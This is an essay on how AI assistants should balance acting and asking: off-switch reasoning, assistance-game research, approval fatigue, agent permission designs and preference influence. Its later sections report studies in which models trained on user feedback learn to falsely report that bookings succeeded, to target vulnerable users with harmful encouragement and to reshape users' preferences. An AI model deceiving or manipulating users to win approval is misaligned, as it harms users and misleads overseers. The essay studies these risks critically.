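A step can be predictable and still be one that the person should think about. Most people accept most invitations from colleagues, so a language model would assign a high probability to "Thursday works for me" and write it. Someone who had never considered whether the meeting was necessary would then be less likely to consider it. An assistant can also keep options open by holding two slots on Thursday while the person decides, but nobody else can book those slots in the meantime, and somebody still has to choose by Thursday.

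### Valuing the person's authority for its own sake

Perhaps the decision is the person's to make, even if they make it badly. The calculation can include this by giving the person's control a value of its own, v. Deferring is then worth 6 − 10e + v. If v is 2, deferring to someone who answers at random is worth 3, more than the 2 from booking the meeting.

In this formulation, a large enough benefit can still outweigh the person's authority. Tang and colleagues' solution for unauthorised actions also works here. The system removes the options it has no authority to choose, then compares the rest. Someone then has to decide which choices belong to the person. The example of the toddler in the car shows that a person's authority has limits, and an adult who says "just pick a time" has handed some of theirs to the system.

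People can also keep the power to step in without making every decision. Ferreira argues that a system should stay uncertain about a person's preferences and condition, and keep ways open for them to correct, redirect or stop it. Stepping in requires less of people than making each decision. For example, someone with no view on whether to meet may still notice that the assistant has invited the wrong colleague.

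Of these replies, only the appeal to authority still supports deferring to a person who has all the facts, can't wait any longer and would answer at random. But that appeal is a moral premise, which the off-switch game can't prove.

### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers had tested assistance games only on very small problems, typically with ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the block-building video game Minecraft. With ten types of block (counting air) and a grid of 11 × 10 × 10, there were more than 10^400 possible goals. The person could see a transparent blueprint of the house, but the assistant couldn't. Both earned a point for each correct block change and lost one for each wrong change.

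An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its guesses early in training were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible moves, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess and Go. The assistant can start with work that suits many houses, such as digging the foundation, but needs much more information about the goal before it adds decorations.

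In simulations, a model of a human player needed 245 actions to build a house alone and 179 with the assistant, which built about a quarter of it. A second assistant, trained to imitate an expert human helper, only reduced the number to 241.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistants on 16 people. Each person built the same house five times, once for practice and then under four conditions in varying order. They rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

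| Assistant | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Trained to imitate an expert | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Human expert | 4.0 |

People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, after it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

The study is good evidence that a machine can infer a complicated goal from what someone does. It is weaker evidence about deferring to the person, because the assistant built its best guess without asking permission and learned from the person's reactions. That works when anyone can undo a mistake by breaking a block. Participants also had a blueprint to follow, so their corrections were probably much more reliable than those of someone still deciding what kind of house they want.

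Later work has mostly been theoretical. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) developed the first efficient methods with a performance guarantee for games that a person and an assistant play repeatedly. In the long run, the pair achieves at least about 63% of the reward that the best joint strategy would have achieved. They also proved that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

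*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a robot can be impossible to correct even when the person knows exactly what they want. In its example, a person and a robot each have one block left to place, and they could be building one of two shapes. The first shape needs both blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the first shape, but the robot starts out 75% sure they want the second. If the person puts a block at the side, this fits both shapes, so the robot is still 60% sure of the second and puts its block on top. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side, so they build the wrong shape either way.

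The robot can solve this by treating the person's move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted a block on top could have made that clear by putting one there, so a block at the side must mean they want the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works in a limited class of games, where people can signal any goal without making a worse move. They tested it only in simulation, where the person always knew which shape to build.

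## What separates proposing from acting?

AssistanceZero could place blocks without asking because its partner could break any that were wrong, but nobody can undo an invitation once a colleague has read it. Designers of assistants for email, shopping and office work therefore usually let the system prepare things freely but make it wait before carrying them out. Exactly where proposing ends and acting begins still matters, because a system can affect other people while preparing something, or wait in a way that hardly gives the person a choice.

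### Effect and consent

A proposal takes effect only once the person consents, while an action takes effect without waiting for them. But people can also consent in advance. Someone who tells the assistant to accept every meeting their manager asks for has authorised those bookings, but each one is still an action because the assistant doesn't wait for the person when the email arrives. The definition concerns when the person gets a say, while Ferreira's mandates and Tang and colleagues' record of permissions concern whether the assistant was entitled to go ahead.

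The email about the budget provides many borderline cases. Suppose the assistant thinks the person wants to meet on Thursday at two and will need to hire a room for $40.

| Step | Effect before the person responds | If the person never responds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a private draft of the appointment | None | It stays a draft | Proposal |
| Add a tentative booking that colleagues can see | The slot looks taken | The slot still looks taken | Action |
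| Book the meeting unless the person vetoes it within ten minutes | None for ten minutes | The assistant books it | Delayed action |
| Move the person's gym session from two to four | The session moves | It stays at four | Action, easy to undo |
| Search for free rooms | Usually none | Nothing happens | Usually neither |
| Fill in the payment form for the room, leaving one click | None, or a short hold on the room | Nobody pays | Proposal |

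A colleague who sees that Thursday at two is taken may move a client to Friday, even though the tentative booking looks like a draft to the calendar's owner. Deleting the booking then frees the slot but doesn't move the client back. If nobody else could see the calendar, the same booking would be only a draft.

Whether a veto is a good arrangement depends on how likely the person is to see the notice in time. In the off-switch example, booking the meeting was worth 2 and letting a perfect judge decide was worth 6. Suppose the person has an even chance of seeing the notice within ten minutes. A veto, where the assistant books the meeting unless the person objects, is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. An offer that lapses unless the person accepts is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3. But if an unwanted meeting is worth −20 instead of −10, booking without asking is worth −2, so the value of the veto falls to 2,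 while the lapsing offer stays at 3.

On expected value alone, then, the assistant should treat silence as a yes whenever it would have been right to book the meeting without asking, since the veto only adds a chance to stop it. But someone who is at the dentist for those ten minutes hasn't consented to anything. Unless they agreed to the arrangement beforehand, the assistant is acting without permission, and Tang and colleagues' method would rule out that option before comparing values.

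Moving the gym session is an action rather than a proposal, even though one click reverses it. An easy undo lowers the threshold for acting, but people can only undo a change they notice, and someone who turns up at the gym at two has noticed too late.

Searching the person's own email for "budget" changes nothing outside the conversation, but searching an outside website sends the search terms to whoever runs the site. Some professional networks also tell members who has looked at their profile, so if an assistant looks up the colleague there, the colleague may find out.

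The payment form is a proposal, but accepting it carelessly could do real damage. Clicking takes the same effort whether the room costs $40 or $4,000, and the assistant has already done the typing that might have made the person stop and think. How much the click counts as consent depends on what the person can see when they click, including the amount and who receives it.

Whether the assistant is proposing or acting depends largely on what happens if the person stays silent. How much harm a mistake does depends on whether the action can be reversed, whether other people can see it, and what it costs. The greater the potential harm, the surer the assistant should be and the more explicit the consent should be. Visibility matters especially because it limits reversibility. Software can restore an old calendar entry, but it can't undo what other people did after seeing the new one.

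### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale, which Johnson and colleagues criticised, sorts machines into ten levels by how much they leave to people. The wording below follows the version that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, with the meeting email added as an example.

| Level | What the computer does | With the meeting email |
|---|---|---|
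| 1 | Nothing | The person reads the email and books the meeting |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Lists every free slot on Thursday |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Suggests two or four o'clock |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Suggests two o'clock |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Shows an invitation and sends it if the person agrees |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Sends the invitation in ten minutes unless the person stops it |
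| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Sends it and reports that it has |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if they ask | Sends it and answers questions about it |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Sends it and may mention it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Manages the calendar by itself |

The line between proposing and acting falls between levels 5 and 6. From level 7 up, the levels differ mostly in whether the person finds out what happened. This matters because people can't undo a change they don't know about. But the scale doesn't measure how much is at stake. An assistant that renames a private file and then reports it is at level 7, two levels above one that waits for a click before spending the person's savings.

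A single number also fits an assistant badly if it does some parts of the work alone and holds back on others. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split the work into four functions and gave each its own level. For the email, these functions are:

- **Acquiring information**: reading the message and both calendars.
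- **Analysing it**: working out that the colleague wants to meet and that three o'clock clashes with something.
- **Choosing what to do**: picking two o'clock.
- **Carrying it out**: sending the invitation.

An assistant can do the reading and analysis by itself, suggest a single time, and send the invitation only when the person approves. The paper's example is a system for intercepting ballistic missiles. It automates most of the work up to the choice of action, but a person keeps complete control over carrying it out.

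Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens recommend choosing levels of automation by first considering how automation affects its users. It may reduce their workload, but it can also leave them less aware of the situation, less practised and too ready to trust the machine. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious its errors would be. On this view, highly automated information gathering can be acceptable if it is reliable, but risky decisions should be automated less.

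Even when the assistant waits for approval, the person isn't in full control, because they are relying on an analysis they probably haven't checked. If the assistant has missed that the colleague is on leave on Thursday, asking for permission to send the invitation won't reveal the mistake.

### Where the assistants of autumn 2026 draw the line

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* announced a set of always-on agents on September 29, 2026. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). A dot can monitor ongoing work, suggest or complete the next steps, and carry what it knows between ChatGPT and the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. It asks for approval before sensitive actions. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings among the jobs that OpenAI says a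 dot can do, so a dot could easily handle the budget email.

OpenAI's December announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, gives more everyday examples. A dot may notice that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy without being asked, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. It may also notice a rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or keep watching for flats that match the owner's budget. Most of this is acquiring and analysing information, and in the refund example the dot stops for approval before contacting the shop.

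Another example is harder to classify. A dot may spot a clash in the shifts at a volunteer event and "help rearrange" them. It is proposing if it shows the organiser a new rota, but if it messages the volunteers to ask who can swap, it has acted, and some of them may change their plans before the organiser has looked.

OpenAI lets users set part of the boundary between proposing and acting. According to its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), people give dots goals and define what the dots can do on their own, partly through "Custom Rules", and a separate check takes place before a dot acts. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* reports that users also decide when agents shared by office teams need permission, and can require it for sending an email or creating a calendar entry. The same software may therefore need permission to book a meeting in one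 team but not in another.

Anthropic opened a research preview of its Claude Duet agent on October 21, 2026 to subscribers in the United States who joined a waiting list. *Introducing Claude Duet* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an agent that sends a short brief each morning, watches the person's connected apps and messages them only when something needs their attention. It also handles tasks such as arranging meetings and building dashboards, and "checks with you before it acts on your behalf".

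The detailed rules are narrower than that promise. According to *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (Pogorelec, 2026), Duet asks people to approve actions such as deleting information, making payments and sending potentially sensitive messages. The request shows the proposed action, its destination and its content, including any recipients. Payments and new accounts need approval every time, and the same rules apply to background routines.

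Duet won't do some things even with approval. It isn't allowed to access someone else's account, trade securities or move money between bank accounts. Anthropic also instructs it never to share passwords, full card numbers or government identity numbers, even if the user asks. These bans make more sense if approval is an imperfect safeguard, since a person who has fallen for a convincing scam might approve the transfer too.

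Anthropic's product page *Claude Duet* uses a scripted conversation to show how these rules might work for the owner of a café business. Duet has filled in a county form for a health permit and asks the owner to approve the $640 fee. The request expires in eight minutes, and Duet treats no answer as a refusal, which is a sensible default for the payment form described in the hard cases.

Then Duet reports that the fee is paid and adds, "I asked the county for Nov 6 or 7", meaning the dates for an inspection. The owner hasn't approved this request in the conversation. The request is an action because the county can see it and may book an inspector. Perhaps the owner gave permission earlier, or perhaps Duet considers a question about dates too harmless to need it. Later the owner tells Duet to send a presentation to an investor. Duet drafts the email but asks, "Send from you?" It may ask because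 the email includes a link to the company's confidential documents. Duet seems to decide when to ask based much more on how sensitive a step is than on whether the person has already requested it.

Approvals also differ in how long they last. Since December 2, dots have been able to sign in to websites with saved passwords. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the person approves the sign-in once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the person clears its cookies. OpenAI says that the AI model doesn't see passwords kept in the password manager 1Password. It also says that its protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk but don't remove it. Someone who lets a dot sign in to a room-hire site for Thursday's meeting may have forgotten about it by the next invitation, when the dot may still need approval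 to pay but won't need it to sign in.

In *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, a tester of ChatGPT Agent, an earlier OpenAI product, noticed the same thing when the agent still seemed to be logged in to LinkedIn almost an hour later. The article also quotes Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who had looked into hiring a human assistant and noticed "how few of our existing structures support intermediate permissions". An assistant is of little use without full authority to act on someone's behalf, but that authority also makes it possible to defraud them. Expiring sign-ins and payments that need approval each time are attempts to create intermediate permissions.

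In an early report on dots, *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) writes that he or she had been one of the biggest sceptics of AI agents, but tried a dot on a whim and was amazed by what it flagged without further instructions. Ortiz was impressed by the dot's ability to notice things, which involves little risk of an unwanted action. One reporter's enthusiasm is also weak evidence of how people feel after the hundredth request for permission. The best evidence on that comes from programmers, who have used such agents for longer.

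### Does approval protect people?

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approve 93% of these requests. They click "approve" so often that they eventually stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which the company calls approval fatigue.

That figure alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful. A careful programmer might refuse all 20 and another 50 that were harmless but unwanted, approving 93%. A programmer who refuses 70 requests at random also approves 93%, but on average stops only one or two of the harmful ones. To tell the two programmers apart, researchers would have to know which requests were harmful and check how many of those each programmer refused.

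If people do pay less attention as requests pile up, extra requests can make them less safe. Say an assistant makes ten requests a day about payments and messages. One in 50 would do $50 of harm if approved, and the person catches 90% of the harmful ones, so the requests prevent an average of $9 of harm a day. Then the assistant starts asking about 90 minor steps a day as well, one in 50 of which would do $1 of harm. The person begins to skim and catches only half of all the harmful requests, which reduces the harm prevented to $5.90 a day. The extra requests would prevent more harm overall only if the person still caught more than 76% of the harmful ones, without counting the time spent answering.

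The numbers are invented, but Anthropic seems to have reasoned similarly. It told Duet's users that "too many requests teach people to tap through them", as Pogorelec reports, and that it would keep adjusting how often Duet asks.

Programmers can also turn approval requests off. Anthropic studied this in February 2026 using Claude Code usage records. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study, reports over 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

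The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% is compatible with closer, equally close or somewhat laxer supervision. Someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, so they have less need to interrupt. People who turn off the requests would have to interrupt more often just to stop the same number of mistakes. Experienced users may have found a better way to supervise by watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, instead of approving every step, but the rise alone doesn't show this.

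The change also may not come from growing trust. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints the study's text, includes Anthropic's caveat that manual approval is the default setting, so some people may just be adjusting the product to suit their preferences for independence. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more relaxed about agents from the start.

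The agents' longest runs alone also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the typical run stayed at about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki. An interruption can help only if somebody is watching, and few people will watch a program work for 45 minutes.

Interrupting works best when the work takes a while and the person can undo it. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file, and they can often test the result. An invitation goes out in under a second, so the colleague may already have it by the time the person sees a reason to interrupt. In December, OpenAI added an activity view to dots, which Ortiz says lets people monitor, stop or redirect background tasks. It should therefore help more with a long search for flats than with a single email. When a step is quick and hard to reverse, the system has to consult the person before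 taking it.

Software can also do some of the approving. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to decide which steps can proceed without asking the user, and Anthropic uses the same classifier in Duet. In Duet, the check runs outside the model that does the work, to protect the check from instructions hidden in web pages. A classifier doesn't get tired of answering, but it checks whether a step matches what the user intended, and someone with an unformed preference may not have intended anything in particular. If a person has said only "sort out the budget thing", the classifier can rule out an unrelated purchase, but it can't determine whether they want a meeting.

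### More choices than yes or no

Even someone who reads every request carefully may want to give an answer the buttons don't allow. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Mixed-Initiative Context* with Contextify, a program that displays a conversation with an AI model as a map. The user can branch off to explore a side question, remove old messages from what the model takes into account, or edit a message directly. The program also suggests changes, such as starting a branch when the topic shifts or returning to the main thread when a side question seems finished. The suggested changes take effect only if the user approves them.

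Six people each designed one product with Contextify and another with ordinary ChatGPT, in varying order, spending 15 minutes on each. In interviews afterwards, participants said they needed more options than accepting or rejecting a suggestion. One wanted to put a suggestion "in another branch and leave it for now". Another feared that an overly proactive AI would reduce people to clicking "accept", and asked, "shouldn't I be the one figuring that out". A third wanted to freeze a line of discussion so that it couldn't affect the others.

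They also disagreed about how much initiative they wanted from the AI. One welcomed suggestions while brainstorming but not after settling on a direction. Another ignored suggestions when confident and welcomed them when out of ideas. A third was happy to let the AI organise everything. Li and colleagues conclude that no single policy would suit everyone at every stage, which fits what Luo and colleagues found with their puzzle players.

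Six people is a very small sample, and only some of their quoted remarks are directly about the accept and reject buttons. Their choices also concerned how to organise a conversation, so putting off an answer did no harm. With the meeting email, the colleague may fill the slot with something else if the user chooses "leave it for now". But it seems natural for people to want a third option when they haven't yet formed a preference, since they can't yet judge whether to accept or reject.

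An editable plan gives people more ways to respond. The assistant writes out the steps it intends to take and lets the person change them before it begins. For the budget email, the plan might be:

1. Reply that Thursday works.
2. Reserve two o'clock to three o'clock.
3. Hire the small meeting room for $40.
4. Ask the colleague to send the figures by Wednesday.
5. Send the invitation.

The person can change the time, replace the room with a phone call, or delete the request for figures. They can let the assistant reserve the slot now but tell it to ask again before paying for anything. In Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's terms, they are setting a different level of automation for each step.

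The advantage grows with the length of the plan. If each of the five steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the plan is entirely right 77% of the time. In the other 23% of cases, someone who can only accept or reject the plan has to throw away the good steps or accept a bad one. If they can edit the plan, they can usually fix a single line. In a similar example from Li and colleagues, an imaginary job applicant finds that the AI has invented a programming skill for their CV. The applicant deletes the claim from the conversation itself so that the AI doesn't later ask practice interview questions about it.

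A plan takes longer to read than a single request, and Li and colleagues warn that richer ways of negotiating add effort to every decision. A person who skims a list of 20 steps and clicks "go" has approved more than someone who skims a single request. Plans also go out of date. If the colleague replies to the first message that they need only one figure, the person's approval of the remaining steps no longer means much, and the assistant should propose a new plan instead of hiring the room.

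A person editing a plan also has to think of any options it leaves out. The plan for the budget email begins by accepting the meeting, so the person would have to come up with the idea of just emailing the figure.

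## Can a proposal change what the person wants?

The plan for the budget email began with the reply "Thursday works". Someone who hasn't decided whether to meet may read that line, find nothing wrong with it and come away wanting the meeting. The argument that this should worry designers has three steps:

1. People form some of their preferences while they are using an assistant.
2. The assistant's proposals affect which preferences they form.
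3. When someone accepts a proposal, that is therefore only weak evidence that it served them.

The first step is well supported for unfamiliar choices, as with Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research suggesting that choosing can change a preference. After a choice, people often value what they chose more and what they rejected less, mostly when their initial preferences were weak. Clicking "accept" may therefore make someone keener on the meeting.

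The third step needs more than the first two, because a proposal can shape a preference and still be good for the person. But the person might have accepted a different proposal just as readily. Suppose an assistant suggests two o'clock to a random half of its users and four o'clock to the other half, and 80% of each group accept. Then at least 60% of users would have accepted either time, so their acceptance doesn't show which time suits them better. Some of them may not mind, which is harmless. But if the assistant only ever suggested two o'clock, 80% of users would accept, and this could be mistaken for evidence that most people prefer two o'clock.

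### Writing with an opinionated assistant

The best evidence for the second step comes from research on writing. Researchers have long known that defaults, the options that take effect if people do nothing, influence people's choices. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether suggested text can influence opinions in a similar way. In the experiment, 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others used an editor in which the language model GPT-3 suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had instructed the model to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad, and did not tell the writers.

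The posts leaned toward the model's side by about half a standard deviation, although people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text. Opinions moved less, by 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable model and 0.19 for the critical one. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable model said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those who disagreed with their model, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

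Jakesch and colleagues didn't measure opinions before the task, but a later study by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and several of the same researchers did. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those who saw biased suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. This held even for the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggested words. Another group read the model's arguments as a list before writing and shifted less, so new information can't explain the whole effect.

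In the other experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who saw biased AI suggestions moved toward the position the suggestions favored, and the control group didn't. Some participants got a warning about the bias before they wrote, and others learned of it right after. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped." About three-quarters of the people who got AI suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

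This is good evidence that suggestions can move opinions, at least briefly. But the researchers deliberately biased the models, the two teams shared members, and nobody checked whether the shifts lasted for weeks.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people straight after a similar writing task while replaying each person's session. Suggestions often arrived while people were still working out what they thought, and they stopped thinking in order to read. They then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, a much easier test to pass than whether they would have said it themselves. One person had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong".

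Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People wrote more about the topics in the suggestions, even when the text they accepted was excluded. Some of this overlap is expected, because the model was continuing what they had already started to write. In the interviews, people said they had felt in control throughout because they could always edit the text later. Feeling in control, which was stronger in the Munich mentoring study when the mentor waited, is therefore a poor guide to whether an assistant has influenced someone.

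People also accept text that has effects they say they don't want. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political issues. An AI model then wrote its own version of each, which they could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the AI's versions, and preferred them to their own in 63% of cases. Readers who didn't know about the AI rated the AI-assisted writers' opinions as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. Most of the writers said they didn't want AI to have this effect. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warning them about such effects didn't reliably change how often they edited the AI's text or preferred it.

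Röttger and colleagues measured how writers came across, not whether their opinions changed. The writers may have known that the text made them sound more extreme and accepted it because it was also clearer. Either way, accepting the paragraph didn't mean they wanted everything in it.

### Why training on approval can reward influence

Röttger and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by having the AI write several versions of each paragraph and using the one they predicted would distort the writer's position least. This cut the exaggeration by more than half, but writers preferred the AI's paragraph in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. A company that chose between the two systems by user approval would keep the one that exaggerates more. Writers had some good reasons to prefer it, since the corrected version also made them seem less clear and less knowledgeable.

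A system that learns from approval over a longer period could also gain approval by changing what people approve of. Suppose an assistant proposes ten meeting times a week to someone who likes to keep their afternoons free. If it avoids afternoons, the person accepts six proposals a week. If it keeps proposing afternoons, they accept only two a week for the first three weeks, but then stop minding and accept nine.

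| | Accepted after 4 weeks | Accepted after 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Work around the preference | 24 | 60 |
| Wear the preference down | 15 | 69 |

Training that rewards acceptances over ten weeks would favour wearing the preference down, without anyone intending it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out the general problem. The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning scores every step with one fixed reward function. In their version, the score also depends on the person's state of mind at that step, θₜ, which the system's actions can change. A system that tries to please the person at every moment maximises

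Σₜ R(θₜ, aₜ)

where aₜ is the system's action at step t. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, showing him conspiracy theories comes out level after two steps and ahead after three.

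Carroll and colleagues prove that if a one-way change, like the one in the afternoon example, would make the person easier to please in the long run, a system that looks far enough ahead will always bring it about. Making the system more short-sighted doesn't reliably help. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the reader's trust only later, so a short-sighted system will choose it when a far-sighted one wouldn't.

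Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can learn to game people's approval. They trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one test, the users couldn't see that a booking tool had failed, and they gave bad ratings when the model told them. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip. In another test, only 2% of the users seeking emotional support would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and gave harmful encouragement only to them.

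The researchers designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so the study doesn't measure how often real people would. The conversations also lasted only one or two turns. The study is strong evidence that training on approval can teach an assistant to exploit weaknesses people already have, but it doesn't test whether an assistant would learn to change someone's preferences over months.

### Which version of the person should count?

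If a person's preferences can change, a designer has to decide which ones the system should serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. Each one either rewards some kinds of unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system can often do nothing.

| What the system aims for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Please the person at each moment | It converts Bob if it has at least three steps |
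| Please the person they are at the end | It converts Bob even if it has only one step |
| Please the person they were at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one |
| Please the person they would have become without it | It can't help them change for the better in ways they wouldn't have managed alone |
| Please them at each moment without changing how their preferences develop | Often it can only do nothing |
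| Please them at the next step only | It shows clickbait |
| Satisfy one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Do only what every version of the person would rate at least as highly as doing nothing | Often it can only do nothing |

Serving a person's original preferences can also backfire. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek badly wants to be a poet. An assistant that serves this preference encourages him, but once he becomes a poet, he hates the life.

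A designer can't tell from the numbers alone which Bob to listen to. If the system had instead introduced him to classical music, which he disliked at first and later loved, the mathematics could be the same, but most people would call the influence good. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that a designer has to know why someone's preference changed before deciding whether a system should follow the change. Ignoring changes is risky too. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which extends the problem from one person to whole populations, warns that systems tied closely to people's past preferences will suit those people less and less as the world changes.

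Kanwal and Tran think that influence is unavoidable and that designers should set limits on it. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values. One of their limits concerns how much these conflict. If D measures the conflict at each step, a system may only follow policies that satisfy

Σₜ γᵗ Dₜ ≤ ε

where γ can give less weight to conflict in the distant future and ε is the most conflict allowed. Suppose the person with the free afternoons was using them to write a book. If they stop minding afternoon meetings but still care about the book, their wants now conflict with their commitments, and this counts against the assistant. A second limit requires that people, looking back with the preferences they have at the end, don't reject what happened.

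Bob might pass both tests. If his values have changed along with his wants, the two don't conflict, and as a conspiracy theorist he doesn't object to how he became one. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation and the distortion of beliefs, and those limits should probably rule out Bob's case. But they present the mathematics as a sketch and leave open how to measure these things in a real person.

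### What would make the influence legitimate?

Economists and philosophers have argued over similar questions about nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. Four standards come up repeatedly, and each fails in some cases.

One standard is **what the person would choose if informed**. This works well if the person doesn't know that their colleague needs only one figure. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein used a standard of this kind in *Nudge*. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that it assumes people have a stable preference ranking underneath their mistakes, when behavioural economics has found that they don't. If someone knows everything about the meeting and still has no view, the standard gives no answer.

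**What people endorse on reflection.** Thaler and Sunstein wrote that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes the economist Robert Sugden's discussion of Thomas, a patient deciding whether to have an operation. Thomas will be happy with his decision whichever way his doctor nudges him, so the doctor can't use his judgement to choose between the nudges. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the standard gives no single answer for some life-changing choices. The standard can also give a wrong answer when a nudge changes people's values so that they approve of it only because it worked, a case Pettigrew (2023) discusses in *Nudging for changing selves*.

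**Whether they regret it later.** *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) gives the example of a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. She knows she would love the child and be glad she had it, but she should still wait until she is better prepared to be a mother. Harman points out that in some of these cases the person will be glad whatever they choose, so the same reasoning would support either choice. This can happen on a smaller scale with the budget, where the person may enjoy the meeting and be glad they went, or email the figure and be glad of the free hour.

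One standard for judging an assistant's influence is whether the person keeps their options. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well by refusing any future request for unhealthy food. An assistant that always preserved her options would have to turn her down, even though she wants to give one up. The standard also misses influence that leaves every option available. For example, a menu that lists "Meet on Thursday" first and "Just send the figure" last may steer the person toward meeting, even though they can still choose either.

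These standards are more useful for spotting possible problems than for ruling them out. If someone regrets what an assistant led them to do, that is a good reason to look into it, but a lack of regret is only weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

### Silence and neutral menus

Defenders of proactive assistants can reply that no alternative is neutral. Kanwal and Tran argue that every design makes some actions easier and others harder. In the budget example, the colleague has already proposed a meeting. If the assistant says nothing, that remains the only proposal, and simply listing free slots would also presuppose that the two will meet.

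This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an assistant can avoid influencing people by keeping quiet, but it doesn't make all influence equally acceptable. A menu in random order pushes people in different directions, while a system trained on acceptances may push millions the same way, toward whatever gets accepted most. Naaman told Science News that changing the votes of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election.

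If an assistant can't avoid influencing what a person wants, it can at least make other options easy to choose. For the budget email, it could offer three replies: one agreeing to meet on Thursday, one offering to send the figures instead, and one asking what the colleague needs. Each should be equally complete and take one click to send, so that the person doesn't agree to meet just because it's easiest. The co-writing experiments didn't test contrasting options like these, and an assistant could still favour one by writing it better.

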